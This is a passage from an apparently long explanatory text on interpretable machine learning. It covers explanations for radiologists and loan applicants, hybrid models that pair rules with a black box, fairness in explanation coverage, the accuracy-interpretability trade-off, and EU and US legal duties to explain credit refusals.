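Narrower groups of users quickly become very small. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists, a large sample for this kind of research. They included 20 neuroradiologists, eight specialists in heart and chest imaging and five in paediatric imaging. Dividing the five paediatric specialists between two kinds of explanation would leave two or three people with each.

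### What users prefer and how well they do

Asking people which explanation they like is easier than testing them, but the answers can mislead. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians were more accurate with boxes when the advice was correct, but their ratings of how useful the two kinds of advice were did not differ significantly. They also agreed with advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was right. The physicians may not have noticed that the explanation was affecting them.

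The opposite can happen too. Hong and colleagues describe a study in which complexity slowed people down without necessarily making them less accurate, as in the earlier experiments with unordered rules, but also made them less satisfied. A lender that chose explanations by satisfaction alone would reject the complex ones, which might be right if its officers are short of time, but not if it mainly cares about accuracy.

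Health professionals' preferences about explanations are somewhat consistent. According to the review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, they are more interested in explanations of individual results than in how a system works overall. They want to know which features mattered, how certain the result is and what happened in similar cases. This is a good reason to offer local explanations to doctors, who treat one patient at a time, but it doesn't show that these explanations improve their decisions.

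Trust is a particularly unreliable guide to the quality of an explanation. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three kinds of explanation for a system that assesses how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, radiologists put the most trust in the one that followed clinical reasoning, although it took more mental effort. An abstract display often reduced their trust, partly because it was hard to interpret. But they also rightly lost confidence when it revealed errors in how the system made decisions. The review of 13 performance studies similarly describes two studies in which explanations of wrong advice made clinicians trust the system less.

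### Explanations adapted to the user

If different users need different explanations, a language model could write one for each user. In the earlier SHAP result, income added 0.38 to the applicant's probability of default and a late payment added 0.09. The loan officer could see these figures, while the applicant could read that her income counted about four times as much as her late payment. She could then ask what that meant, and the language model could explain it again. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that timing, tone and the history of such a conversation affect what people take from an explanation, so researchers should study the conversation as well as the content.

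*GFGE* (2026) points out that recipients interpret an explanation using their own beliefs and background knowledge, and may take it to mean something the analyst didn't intend. For example, an applicant might think 0.38 was her chance of defaulting. A conversation should help because she can reveal the misunderstanding and the system can correct it.

But each rewrite can also introduce an error. Suppose the language model tells the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had paid on time. That explanation is simple, friendly and relevant to her, but the SHAP figures don't support it, because they don't show what the network would do with a different application. Even if she subtracted 0.09 from her predicted probability of 0.62, she would get 0.53, still far above the lender's limit of 0.30. The lender could reduce this risk by setting the facts in advance and letting the language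 model change only the wording and the level of detail.

Evidence that adaptation improves decisions is still thin. An experiment by Spitzer and colleagues shows that the format of a language model's explanation can affect radiologists' diagnoses, but it compared fixed formats and didn't adapt them to each radiologist. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the results, radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors routinely use such lists. Adapting explanations to what readers are used to is therefore not always safe.

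Explanations adapted to their readers might outperform standard ones simply because they are better written. To test for this, researchers could give one group of loan officers explanations written for them, another the standard version, and a third explanations written for applicants. If officers did equally well with both rewritten versions, adaptation to the reader wouldn't be the cause of any improvement over the standard one. The test should also include cases in which the model is wrong, since an explanation that suits its reader may make bad advice easier to accept.

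## Models that are transparent for only some inputs

A lender could use a few simple rules to decide the easy applications and a neural network to decide the rest. The interpretability of such a hybrid varies with the input by design. The lender can give applicants the exact reason for any decision made by a rule, but its explanations of the other decisions are limited to what it can work out about a black box.

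### The hybrid rule set

Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, proposed a hybrid with two sets of rules. "Positive" means the outcome that the model is meant to detect, such as default. The model works in three steps:

1. If the input matches any positive rule, the output is positive.
2. If not, and the input matches any negative rule, the output is negative.
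3. If it matches no rule at all, the black box decides.

Suppose the lender has two positive rules, "income under $30,000 and at least one late payment" and "more than three late payments". Its only negative rule is "income of $60,000 or more and no late payments". The applicant with an income of $28,000 and one late payment matches the first positive rule, so the lender refuses her. That rule is the complete reason for the decision, because the lender did not use the network to make it.

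A second applicant earns $45,000 and has no late payments. He matches neither positive rule, and his income is too low for the negative one, so his application goes to the network. It gives a default probability of 0.34, which is above the lender's limit of 0.30, and the lender refuses him too. The loan officer can tell him exactly why the network handled his case, but not why it refused him. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) suggests adding a post hoc explanation in such cases, but it may not be faithful to the network.

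Wang calls the share of inputs that the rules decide the model's transparency. It is 0 for a pure black box and 1 for a model made only of rules. (It equals coverage only for users who can follow the rules.) Training looks for the rules that minimise

error + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × transparency,

where error is the share of wrong predictions by the whole hybrid. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ set the cost of an extra rule and the value of extra transparency. Suppose θ₁ is 0.005, and a fourth rule would raise transparency from 60% to 75% but also raise the error from 10% to 12%. Adding the rule costs 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025 and gains 0.15 × θ₂, so it is worthwhile only if θ₂ is more than about 0.17.

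Wang measured how many inputs the rules could take over without making the hybrid less accurate than the black box. The ranges cover three types of black box, except for the restaurant reviews, which had one:

| Prediction | Accuracy of the black box | Share that rules could decide at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 82% | 89–91% |
| Outcomes in a survey of young people exposed to violence | 90–91% | 61–82% |
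| Reoffending | 69–74% | 65–82% |
| Whether a restaurant review is positive | 76% | 43% |
| Hospital readmission of diabetes patients | 64% | 10–26% |

None of these hybrids needed more than five rules. The shares may be slightly too high, because each is the highest found on the test data.

Transparency can also reduce accuracy. Wang trained a network to predict which medical crowdfunding appeals would fail, and it was 96% accurate. A hybrid with seven rules decided 82% of the cases by rule, but it was only 77% accurate. Predicting by rule was harder because the rules used only facts known at launch, while the network also used a week of activity.

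### Controlling how much the rules decide

Wang's training method adds and removes rules partly at random. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) found that repeated runs with the same settings could produce very different levels of transparency. Adjusting the weight on transparency didn't give precise control either. On US census data about income, transparency jumped from 0 to 0.5 when the weight reached about 0.01.

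Such a jump can happen even without randomness. Suppose the best hybrids with 0%, 30% and 50% transparency have errors of 10%, 12% and 12.5%, and the number of rules doesn't matter. The first scores best when θ₂ is below 0.05, and the third scores best when θ₂ is above it. The second never scores best, although it is the most accurate choice for a lender that requires at least 30% transparency. Schwartz and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty can miss good compromises, though it made almost no difference in their experiments with trees.

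A later method, the companion rule list, produces several hybrids at once by placing the black box after the first rule, the second rule and so on. It was also unstable. In half of the runs on data about US defendants, a user who wanted transparency of at least 0.5 would have had to accept about 0.75.

Ferry and colleagues' remedy, HybridCORELS, makes the minimum transparency a strict requirement. It searches systematically through ordered lists of rules and discards any list that decides too few training examples. If the search finishes, it proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules scores better. This guarantee doesn't cover the black box. Transparency on new data was very close to that on the training data.

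In the census income data and a larger employment dataset, HybridCORELS could use rules to classify about 70% of people with no loss of accuracy. Its hybrid models were usually at least as accurate as those from the two earlier methods at the same level of transparency.

### When a hybrid is more accurate than its black box

A hybrid is more accurate than its black box if the rules make fewer mistakes than the black box would on the inputs the rules decide. This can happen because a complex model with limited training data picks up accidental patterns. Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 36 squares, each of which a model labels 0 or 1, which gives 2³⁶ possible models. If a simple model divides the middle 16 squares into four blocks and gives every square in a block the same label, only 2²⁴ possibilities remain, so there are far fewer ways to fit the data by accident.

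They also prove a limit on the chance that a trained hybrid has an error above ε. Apart from two correction terms, the limit is

|H_c| × ((1 − C)e^(−ε) + C)^M + |H_s| × (Ce^(−ε) + 1 − C)^M,

where |H_c| and |H_s| are the numbers of possible complex and simple models, C is the transparency and M is the number of training examples. The first term grows with C, because the complex model has fewer examples to learn from, and the second shrinks. The limit is therefore lowest at some intermediate transparency. The proof assumes that a perfect hybrid exists and that its division of the inputs is already known. Ferry and colleagues warn that the limit is too loose to show which transparency is best in practice.

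The order of training also matters. Earlier methods trained the black box first, as did one of the two versions of HybridCORELS described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). This order lets the rules correct the black box's known mistakes. The other version trains the rules first and gives the remaining examples extra weight when it trains the black box. In tests with one type of black box, a weight of about 7.4 improved accuracy on those remaining inputs in 93% of experiments, but much larger weights sometimes reduced it.

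Training the rules first produced hybrids that were consistently more accurate than the black box alone on the data about defendants. One of them was right 68.1% of the time and decided 42.7% of cases with three rules:

- No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: won't reoffend.
- More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend.
- One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: won't reoffend.

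A random forest, which combines many decision trees, decided the other cases.

### Newer hybrids

Recent work has extended hybrids from rules to trees. Schwartz and colleagues tried growing an ordinary tree and then letting some of its leaves pass their inputs to the black box. A leaf passes its inputs on if the black box's error rate on them, plus a fixed penalty, is lower than the leaf's own. With a penalty of 5 percentage points, a leaf that is wrong for 12% of its applicants would pass all its applicants to a black box that is wrong for 5% of them.

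Averaged over 15 datasets, this simple conversion did nearly as well as methods that account for the black box while growing the tree, with all the methods within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Schwartz and colleagues also prove that conversion is at most 12.5 points worse than the best possible tree if the original tree is optimal and the black box is equally accurate everywhere. A lender that already has a good tree may therefore not need a new one.

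*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) uses several small trees in sequence. Each tree either decides or passes the input on, and a black box handles the inputs that no tree decides. When the black box decided about 40% of inputs, accuracy on all 25 datasets was within 2% of XGBoost, a strong method that combines many trees. Inputs that go through several trees get longer explanations.

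*MoRE-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to adapt the rules and trains a separate gate to send as many inputs as possible to the rules without losing accuracy. The gate may make the routing harder to explain, because an applicant could match a rule and still go to the black box.

### A different small tree for each region

Another approach keeps the network in charge of every decision but trains it to behave simply. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how the regional penalty mentioned earlier works. A separate tree imitates the network in each predefined region, and training minimises

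prediction error + λ × the largest average path length in any region.

Penalising the sum of all regions' path lengths doesn't work as well, because the network can lower the total by making an easy region trivial, for example by giving every input in it the same output, while a hard region stays complex. But penalising only the worst region made training about nine times slower, since two regions could alternate as the worst. Wu and colleagues solved this by penalising a few of the most complex regions at once.

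On artificial data with five regions, the regional penalty gave 93% accuracy with trees that needed about eight tests per input, compared with 85% accuracy and about six tests for a single penalty on the whole network. For patients in intensive care, the regions reflected how ill they were or which unit was treating them. One specialist said the trees matched his own categories of patient, which is encouraging but is only one person's opinion.

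This method gives every patient a short path through a decision tree, but the path may not be the reason for the network's output. The trees agreed with the networks on 88% to 91% of inputs across six datasets. Wu and colleagues consider some disagreement desirable because it lets the network handle difficult cases in a more complex way. A hybrid rule set might decide only 70% of cases by rule, but its explanations for those cases are always exact. In both designs, difficult cases are the most likely to lack a faithful explanation.

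### Who is left without an explanation

The main objection to hybrids is that the black box may handle the cases that most need explaining. Wang compares a hybrid to a hospital where junior staff treat textbook cases and experienced doctors see the unusual ones. But a network can't give reasons in the same way an experienced doctor can when a patient asks.

The evidence supports at least part of the objection. In the survey of young people, accuracy stayed almost flat until the rules handled about 70% of cases, and then fell quickly. Heile and colleagues report that the black box's error rate on the inputs it receives can be more than ten times the simple model's rate on the others. Part of that difference comes from the training method, which tends to send the black box inputs it has overfitted, where it looks more accurate than it is.

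Disputed cases can differ from hard ones, since an applicant can contest a refusal that follows from a clear rule. But the rules may mostly explain decisions that nobody contests. One of Wang's hybrids for the survey decided 78% of cases with a single negative rule and left every positive prediction to the black box. If a lender's hybrid approved 78% of applicants by rule and left every refusal to the black box, the lender could report 78% transparency but be unable to explain any refusal.

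The people without explanations may also belong mostly to one group. In the three-rule model for defendants, every rule requires an age of at least 24, so the random forest decides every case involving someone younger. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measures this imbalance by subtracting the lowest coverage of any group from the highest. Suppose four-fifths of a lender's applicants are employees and the rest are self-employed, and its rules cover 80% of applications from employees and 30% of those from self-employed people. Overall coverage is 70%, but the gap between the groups is 50 points.

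The tests covered four training methods and three datasets, with groups defined by age, gender and race. In some cases, the gap between groups in how often the rules covered them was close to 100 percentage points. With Wang's method, the rules generally covered African-American defendants less often than other defendants. Differences in the fidelity of post hoc explanations are a separate problem, and could further disadvantage a group whose cases mostly go to the black box.

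The gaps were usually largest when the rules decided 25% to 75% of cases. This is partly because coverage limits how large the gap can be. With two groups of equal size, the gap can reach 100 points at 50% coverage but can't exceed 10 points at 95%.

Whether a person gets an explanation can also be arbitrary. Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained thousands of hybrids on resampled data and compared those with similar transparency and accuracy. If a share q of them covers a person, that person's arbitrariness is 1 − 2|q − ½|, which is 0 if all or none of the hybrids cover the person and 1 if exactly half do. Arbitrariness was highest at intermediate levels of transparency.

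How serious these problems are depends on which model would be used instead. A hybrid gives some applicants an exact reason, and the others get explanations no worse than if a network made every decision. But if the alternative is a scorecard that everyone can follow, the hybrid is more accurate but leaves some people without reasons they would otherwise have had.

### Reporting coverage and involving a person

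One response is to report coverage by group and limit the gap between groups. Jabbar Zare and colleagues added a 5-point limit to HybridCORELS. On the defendant data, the gaps shrank substantially, including on new cases, while accuracy hardly changed and the models needed few extra rules. But arbitrariness stayed about the same, and the limit applies only to groups that someone has chosen to measure. A lender should probably also report coverage separately for refusals, since a hybrid could cover every group equally and still explain only approvals.

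Another response is to send uncovered cases to a person. Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could check the black box's decisions on them. A lender with 20,000 applications a year and 70% coverage would have 6,000 to check, or about 24 per working day. But a reviewer who sees only the network's output has little to check and may have to assess the application from scratch.

The lender could instead let the reviewer decide and give reasons. Schwartz and colleagues note that their method is mathematically similar to "learning to defer", in which a model passes some cases to a human expert to reduce mistakes. The lender would then need to retrain the hybrid, because a loan officer may not beat the rules on the same cases as a network does. Coverage by group would still matter, since applicants referred to a person would probably wait longer for a decision.

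## Choosing a model class for a given decision

A lender that doesn't want a hybrid still has to choose between a tree, a scorecard and something less transparent. The best choice depends on who has to understand the model, what they need to do with it, and for which inputs. It also depends on whether the lender can accept failures on a few inputs or has to rule them out.

### Three people with different needs

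An auditor who checks a lender for discrimination needs to understand the whole model. Explanations of single decisions are a poor substitute because averaging them can hide a feature that helps some applicants and hurts others. A nearest-neighbour model would therefore suit the auditor badly, even though it can show five similar cases for every decision. The auditor has days to do the work and can use a computer, so a tree with 60 leaves may be simple enough. The auditor can accept not understanding a few decisions if they are scattered, but not if they mostly concern one group, because they could then hide the discrimination the audit is meant to find.

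A clinician deciding whether to follow a model's prediction for one patient needs to understand that prediction, usually within minutes. The rest of the model hardly matters, so a decision tree with thousands of leaves would do if this patient's path has four tests on familiar measurements. If the software has no usable explanation for some patients and makes this clear, the clinician can fall back on her own judgement. She loses some of the model's benefit for those patients, but that isn't necessarily a reason to reject the model.

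A refused applicant wants to check the decision for mistakes or find out what to change. Explanations that cover 99% of cases don't help her if hers is in the other 1%, and she has no use for explanations of approvals. If the lender owes every refused applicant a reason, it has to rule out even rare failures to explain a refusal.

The same model may have to serve all three kinds of user. A lender that uses a scorecard could give the auditor the full scorecard, let loan officers add up the points, and tell each refused applicant which features lost them the most points. With a less transparent model, the lender may need a different method for each explanation and have to check each one's fidelity to the model.

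### Approximation error and estimation error

Requiring an interpretable model can make predictions less accurate, more accurate or neither. Dziugaite and colleagues explain why by splitting the error of a trained model ĥ into two parts:

R(ĥ) = R\*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R\*(H)].

R(ĥ) is the probability that the trained model is wrong about a new input, and R\*(H) is the same probability for the best model in the class H. The difference between them is the estimation error, which arises because the lender has to choose a model using limited data. The approximation error would remain even if the lender found the best model in the class.

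Restricting the class to its interpretable subset H_I can't lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit the training examples by accident. The effect on accuracy depends on which change is larger. Suppose the best model in H is wrong 8% of the time and the best in H_I is wrong 11% of the time:

| Past loans in the training data | Error with H | Error with H_I | Effect of the restriction |
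|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% + 8% = 16% | 11% + 2% = 13% | Helps |
| 4,000 | 8% + 4% = 12% | 11% + 1% = 12% | Makes no difference |
| 100,000 | 8% + 0.8% = 8.8% | 11% + 0.2% = 11.2% | Hurts |

The estimation errors in this example halve each time the data quadruples, as does the standard theoretical limit on them. To derive the limit, suppose that every model's error on the training data is within 3 points of its true error. The trained model does at least as well on the training data as the best model in the class. Its true error can therefore be at most 6 points higher than the best model's, since training error may understate the trained model's true error by up to 3 points and overstate the best model's by up to 3.

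The gap between training error and true error depends on how flexible the class is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. For scorecards with four features, d is 5. With m training examples, the largest gap in the class is roughly proportional to √(d/m). If a lender has far more examples than the VC dimension of its larger class, its estimation error is already small, and restricting the class can hardly reduce it.

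With less data, it is harder to predict which class will do better. A class with a huge VC dimension can still behave like a small one on a particular kind of data. If H contains a nearly perfect model and H_I doesn't, the estimation error in H may also shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. The larger class could then produce the more accurate model even with a modest number of past loans.

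### A short rule that is hard to find

The lender's data may support an accurate, readable rule that no practical algorithm can find. The earlier rule with three lists of conditions is an example. Its equivalent long version is a set of requirements, each of the form "one condition from A, or one from B, or one from C".

Suppose each condition tests one of 12 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the applicant owns a home. Each of the three lists can require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. That makes 3³⁶ possible short rules, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Checking them all at a billion per second would take nearly five years, and each extra fact multiplies the time by 27. More efficient searches skip most of the candidates, but the problem remains intractable in general.

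The long version is easy to learn. With 12 facts, there are only 24³ = 13,824 possible requirements, because each of the three places can hold any fact or its opposite. The software starts with all of them and deletes every requirement that at least one approved applicant in the training data fails. If a perfect short rule exists, no approved applicant fails the requirements in its long version, so they all stay on the list. The list therefore also refuses everyone in the data whom the short rule refuses.

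Both forms can represent the short rule perfectly, so neither has any approximation error. The difficulty is what Dziugaite and colleagues call optimisation error, the gap between the best possible result on the training data and the best one the software can find in the time available. Learning the long version first doesn't avoid this, because if there were a fast way to turn it into an accurate short rule, short rules would be easy to learn after all.

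The short, readable form can need much more computing than the long one, but it has an advantage when data is scarce. The limits that Dziugaite and colleagues quote imply that about 1,500 past loans are enough to get its error below 10% with 95% confidence, compared with about 52,000 for the long form.

### How much accuracy interpretability costs in practice

Researchers still disagree about how common the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp that expects more accurate models to be harder to explain and another that says this is uncommon in practice.

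In the hybrid models described earlier, simple rules could replace a black box without losing accuracy for most credit card cases but for few hospital readmissions. This suggests that the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model varies widely between tasks, though these results don't show how much would be lost by giving up the black box altogether.

A lender can use its own data to measure how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model. Fazelpour suggests considering the set of models whose error is within some margin of the lowest achievable. These models can differ greatly in other ways, and requiring interpretability lowers accuracy by more than the margin only if none of them is interpretable. If the best available model is wrong 10% of the time and the lender's scorecard is wrong 12.5% of the time, the scorecard is in the set for a margin of 3 percentage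 points but not for a margin of 1 point. The lender therefore has to decide how large a difference matters before it can say whether there is a trade-off.

Garouani and colleagues favour a compromise in which developers build known rules into a neural network during training. They argue that this reduces the need for explanations, because people can be confident the network will follow the rules. An applicant could rely on a rule such as "a higher income never counts against you", but if the rules didn't settle her case, she still wouldn't know why she was refused. Garouani and colleagues also note that most implementations are demonstrations or aren't readily available.

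### Accurate models and accurate decisions

Some philosophers argue that accuracy should come first in medical diagnosis, but interpretability should come first when institutions allocate scarce resources and owe people a fair procedure. Fazelpour thinks this is too simple, because a model's accuracy isn't the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

Suppose an opaque model is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 applicants. Loan officers can't tell which ones, so they correct only 5 and 95 errors remain. A scorecard is wrong about 125, but officers can see what it leaves out. They correct 45 of its errors and wrongly overturn 10 good decisions, which leaves 90 errors. The less accurate model then leads to slightly better decisions.

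It is unclear whether officers would correct 45 errors. The physicians in the chest X-ray experiment usually failed to correct wrong advice, despite the explanations. Fazelpour cites a study in which highlighting the most important parts of an input made people rely on a model more and check it less. In another study, people trusted predictions less once they saw that a simple decision tree had made them. A lender should therefore test its officers with each model before assuming that a readable one will help them.

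Retraining a model on new loans can cause a similar problem. The new model may be more accurate overall but less accurate for the kinds of applicants for whom officers had learned to trust the old one. Fazelpour points out that it can be worth giving up some accuracy to keep the new model consistent with what users have learned about the old one. This is probably easier with a scorecard, because officers can see which points have changed.

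### Why simple models can be unfair

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that, in their formal framework, any simple model has a more complex alternative that is both more efficient and more equitable. They also show that simplifying a model creates a reason to use group membership against disadvantaged people, even if membership had no predictive value before.

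An example with 1,000 applicants shows how this can happen. Suppose 200 of them belong to a disadvantaged group, and 100 of those have a credit history. Of the other 800, 700 have one. The lender approves everyone with a credit history. Applicants without one repay 90% of the time if they have always paid their rent and 60% of the time if they haven't. Among applicants without a credit history, 40% of those in the disadvantaged group have always paid their rent, compared with 60% of the rest. The lender needs a repayment rate of at least 77% to make money.

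If the model leaves out rent, it treats all 200 applicants without a credit history the same. They repay 75% of the time on average, so the lender refuses them all. But the average is 72% for the disadvantaged group and 78% for the others, so the lender could make more money by using group membership. With rent in the model, group membership adds no information about repayment, because people with the same rent record repay equally often in both groups.

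| What the model uses | Disadvantaged applicants approved | Other applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 50% | 88% |
| Credit history and group membership | 50% | 100% |
| Credit history and rent record | 70% | 95% |

Leaving out the rent record hurts 40 disadvantaged applicants who would probably have repaid. Using group membership in its place widens the gap in approval rates from about 38 points to 50. Adding the rent record narrows the gap to 25 points and also makes more money.

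However, the argument doesn't show that the lender needs a black box. The best of the three models adds only one question about rent, and any loan officer could follow it. The same argument applies to each improved model while it remains simple, so the conflict remains. But the lender can get some of the benefit before the model becomes unreadable, and should probably look first for missing features that matter mainly to disadvantaged applicants.

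The theory also compares simple models with an ideal in which the lender knows the true repayment rate for every kind of applicant. In practice, a complex model has to estimate these rates, and its estimates may be worst for small groups with few past loans.

A more complex model does not help if it predicts the wrong thing. Fazelpour describes a healthcare system that used patients' medical spending to measure how much care they needed. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a more accurate prediction of spending could have made the system less fair. The remedy was to change what the model predicted, regardless of its class.

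### Comparing the total cost

A lender can weigh accuracy against understanding by assigning a loss to each kind of failure. Suppose it is choosing among three models: the tree and the scorecard from the earlier step-counting example, and an ensemble of hundreds of trees. For every 1,000 applicants, the tree makes 120 errors, the scorecard 125 and the ensemble 100. The lender assigns a loss of 10 units to each error and 1 unit to each decision that the loan officer can't explain.

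The tree's paths for 100 decisions are too long for either kind of officer to follow, so those decisions are unexplained. The scorecard explains every decision to officers who can follow eight steps, but none to those who can follow only five. All of the ensemble's decisions count as unexplained.

| Model | Cost of errors | Total cost, officers who follow 5 steps | Total cost, officers who follow 8 steps |
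|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Scorecard | 1,250 | 2,250 | 1,250 |
| Ensemble | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The tree is best for officers who can follow five steps, and the scorecard for those who can follow eight. The ensemble makes the fewest errors but is never the best choice at these prices.

If an unexplained decision costs only 0.1, the ensemble has the lowest total cost for both kinds of officer, at 1,100, compared with 1,210 for the tree and at least 1,250 for the scorecard. Once an unexplained decision costs more than about 0.22, the tree has a lower total cost than the ensemble. For officers who can follow eight steps, the scorecard has a lower total cost than the tree above 0.5. The lender therefore needs to know only roughly which of these ranges the cost of an unexplained decision falls in.

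If every decision must have an explanation, no price on an unexplained decision is high enough. Only the scorecard meets this requirement, and only for officers who can follow eight steps. The lender would have to train the other officers or find a simpler model. A tree with no path longer than five tests would explain every decision, and it could make up to 130 errors before it cost more than the original tree.

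When a lender employs both kinds of officer, the scorecard is cheaper than the tree only if officers who can follow eight steps handle more than 95% of applications. Training every officer to follow eight steps and using the scorecard would save 50 units per 1,000 applications compared with using the tree. For a lender with 20,000 applications a year, that is 1,000 units, or the cost of 100 errors.

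The result also depends on who needs explanations. Suppose only refusals need one, each model refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants, and the tree's long paths are equally common among refusals and approvals. For officers who can follow eight steps, the tree costs 1,230, the scorecard 1,250 and the ensemble 1,300. The tree is now best for both kinds of officer, because its unexplained approvals no longer count.

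Treating all of the ensemble's decisions as unexplained is a strict assumption, since software can produce SHAP values or a counterfactual for each one. Results from Günther and colleagues support it, suggesting that such explanations may not be informative about a complex model. But if a lender accepted them for 70% of applicants, the ensemble would cost 1,300, the same as the tree. At 75%, it would match the scorecard's best result. The choice of model can therefore depend more on what the lender accepts as an explanation than on small differences in accuracy.

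Those differences are also uncertain. The tree and the scorecard differ by five errors per 1,000 applicants. If the lender tested each model on a different 20,000 people, the margin of error on that difference would be about six errors per 1,000. Testing both models on the same people would narrow it. The ensemble makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 than the tree, and that difference is fairly reliable with that much data, but not with a test of 1,000 people.

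A single total can also hide which groups bear the cost, so a lender may want to set a minimum coverage for each group before comparing costs.

### What the law requires in the European Union

An unexplained refusal may be only a drawback, or the law may forbid it. In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. This right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

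The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this right includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her it had given equal weight to certain facts about her, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

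The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Austrian court could, however, accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

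The judgment doesn't prescribe a model class. A four-line scorecard might be concise enough to show an applicant directly, but a decision-tree path with 12 tests probably needs a summary. The lender could also use the ensemble and tell a refused applicant that an income of $35,000 would have led to approval, if that is true. Günther and colleagues would not count such a statement as informative without some guarantee about the model, so their standard is stricter than the one the Court suggested.

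The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" limits which post hoc explanations are acceptable. A summary model that reproduces a refusal using a feature the real model ignores would seem to fail this requirement, even if the two models always give the same output.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for companies, the right also covers decisions in which a person takes part, so a lender can't avoid it by having a loan officer approve each refusal.

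The start date of Article 86 is unclear. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, so on the wording of the Act, the article has applied since August 2026. But it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so as of December 2026, a lender could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until those rules apply.

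Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduced an ensemble before December 2027 and left its design unchanged might never have to give explanations under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply to fully automated refusals.

### What US lenders have to tell refused applicants

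In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply to credit decisions whether a person or a model makes them. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the pass mark isn't enough.

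The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also requires the lender to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. US law therefore emphasizes fidelity more, while the EU judgment also requires that the recipient be able to understand the explanation.

The commentary accepts several ways to find the main reasons in a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average for all applicants. For the applicant with an income of $28,000 and the lender's usual scorecard, the comparison might look like this:

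| Feature | Her points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 28 | 50 | −22 |
| Years in the job | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | −20 | −25 | +5 |
| Late payments | −10 | −4 | −6 |

The lender would tell the applicant that her income was too low and that she had a late payment. A loan officer can produce this notice by hand and check it.

A lender with an ensemble can also rank features by their SHAP values and print the top four in a refusal notice, but nobody can check the result by hand, and another explanation method may give a different ranking. If regulators accept such notices as giving the actual reasons, and the lender is satisfied with them too, all the ensemble's decisions in the cost comparison count as explained. Its total cost then falls to 1,000, below that of both the tree and the scorecard. If regulators reject the notices, the lender can't use the ensemble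 to refuse anyone, however few errors it makes.
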